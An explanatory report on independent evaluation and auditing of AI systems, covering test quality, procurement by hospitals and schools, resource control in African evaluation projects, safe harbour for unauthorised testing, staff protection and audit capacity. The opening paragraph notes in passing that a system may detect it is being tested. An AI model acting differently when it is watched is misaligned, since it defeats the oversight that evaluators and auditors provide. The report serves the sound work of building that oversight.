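AI systems are harder to measure than consumer products or company accounts. An inspector can test a toaster against a settled standard, and the toaster won't change after it is sold. Accountants have agreed definitions of revenue and debt. AI evaluators often disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, the system may detect that it is being tested, and the developer may change it the following week. An AI inspection body could quickly copy the TÜV's accreditation and record-keeping, but it would still have to develop tests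 of comparable quality.

### Hospitals, schools, employers and public buyers

Most plans for licensing evaluators focus on catastrophic risks from a few leading developers. Kalkar and colleagues object that this neglects the organisations that use AI. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. They also point out that one model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need independent verification.

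A hospital buying software that summarises patient notes needs to know how often the software omits an allergy when it is used on the hospital's own notes, with the hospital's staff checking the summaries. A school buying an AI tutor needs to know whether it helps the school's pupils learn. A general score for the model inside the product doesn't measure either of these things.

Buyers often can't test a system thoroughly without information from the supplier. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. The agency couldn't give state auditors complete and timely data, which hindered their audits. Laws on verification should therefore make developers share information with whoever evaluates the finished product, under rules that protect trade secrets.

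Some private certification already exists for business users. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and testing for it involves thousands of hostile scenarios, repeated every quarter. The standard's first authorised auditor, Schellman, says that it collects audit evidence while the AI Underwriting Company runs the technical tests and issues the certificate (Schellman, 2026). As an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company has a good reason to test carefully, but it also earns money by attracting customers, so buyers should ask to see the test results as well as the certificate.

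Government buyers have more bargaining power than a single school. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits for systems they buy, with the strictest rules in fields such as health and defence. Smaller organisations could share the cost of a test. For example, 100 hospitals could jointly pay for one method and scoring guide, and each could use them to test a system on 50 of its own cases.

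### Who controls evaluation in Africa

Evaluators outside the richest countries often depend on others for computing, money and access to models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. For each project, they asked who decided what to test and who controlled the resources needed to run it.

In four projects, outsiders controlled the resources and all or most of the design. For one study of ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images, but a team in Barcelona designed the evaluation and did the analysis. The study ran on a single consumer graphics processor, so a lack of hardware can't explain the division of work. Adan and colleagues attribute it to differences in expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

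In five more projects, Africans led the design but didn't control the infrastructure for running tests. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing. AfroBench covered 64 African languages using time-limited credits from two providers. Two of the five projects critiqued existing work and didn't run models.

The last three projects had more control. Lelapa AI in South Africa used eight advanced processors through free credits from Microsoft, and Adan and colleagues rated its independence as partial. They gave a high rating only to Sunbird AI in Uganda, which paid for about 20 hours of processor time with a foundation grant, and the SAfriSenti team in South Africa, which used its own institutions' hardware and inexpensive cloud services. Useful independent work can evidently cost very little, but neither team had secured computing for future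 work. None of the five projects that benchmarked capabilities documented access to models before release, so their results came too late to affect a release decision.

The International Network's joint tests had a similar division of labour. Kenya's institute labelled answers in one exercise and wrote new fraud and phishing tasks in the next, but the published records don't show it running a model in either. The automatic graders in the second exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, Kenya's national language. Canada's institute had no documented role in running models either, so low national income doesn't fully explain the division.

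Twelve projects can't establish how common these arrangements are. The link between controlling resources and being independent is also partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It is still sensible to give partners direct access to models, let each lead part of a joint test, and fund institutions for several years, as they recommend. Without these measures, an evaluator may publish one good result and be unable to test the next model.

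### Researchers who test without permission

Some tests work only if the developer doesn't know about them. For example, a researcher testing whether a developer notices harmful requests spread over several accounts would learn little if the developer had approved those accounts. But using unapproved accounts may break the terms of service, and the developer could close them or sue the researcher.

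Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, researchers would have to report flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. After a dispute, they would have to show they had met these conditions. Developers could promise much of this protection now, as many companies already do for people who report security flaws.

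A safe harbour of this kind wouldn't excuse a researcher who broke into a hospital's computers to test a model. A developer's promise can't bind other companies either, so it protects a researcher only from that developer.

People inside AI companies may need protection as well. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three violated its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an auditor what is missing from the files.

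### How many audits the field could do

There are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. If 36 organisations each had ten qualified people who could spend half their time on audits, they would have 180 person-years available each year. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people four months, or 3.3 person-years, the field could do roughly 54 a year.

That would be enough for one audit of each of the 30 or so models that analysts expect to exceed the American states' computing threshold by 2027. Auditing the 200 expected by 2030 would take almost four times as many people. The staffing figures are guesses, and 54 audits is probably too high because many organisations specialise, and a cybersecurity team can't do the work of a missing biologist.

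Money is probably the smaller obstacle. At $1 million each, 200 audits would cost $200 million a year. The PCAOB, which only oversees financial auditors, has a 2026 budget of $362.1 million (SEC, 2026), funded mostly by a fee on public companies and brokers. When it launched, AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage founded, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

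Qualified people are harder to find. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics and graduate students to work on audits part-time, and letting specialists without full accreditation do limited tasks under a lead auditor. Automated tests would also save time. These measures could plausibly multiply the number of audits of leading developers, but they wouldn't supply an outside evaluator for every school or hospital. Most schools and hospitals will need a shared test that their own staff can run, with specialists checking a sample of the results.
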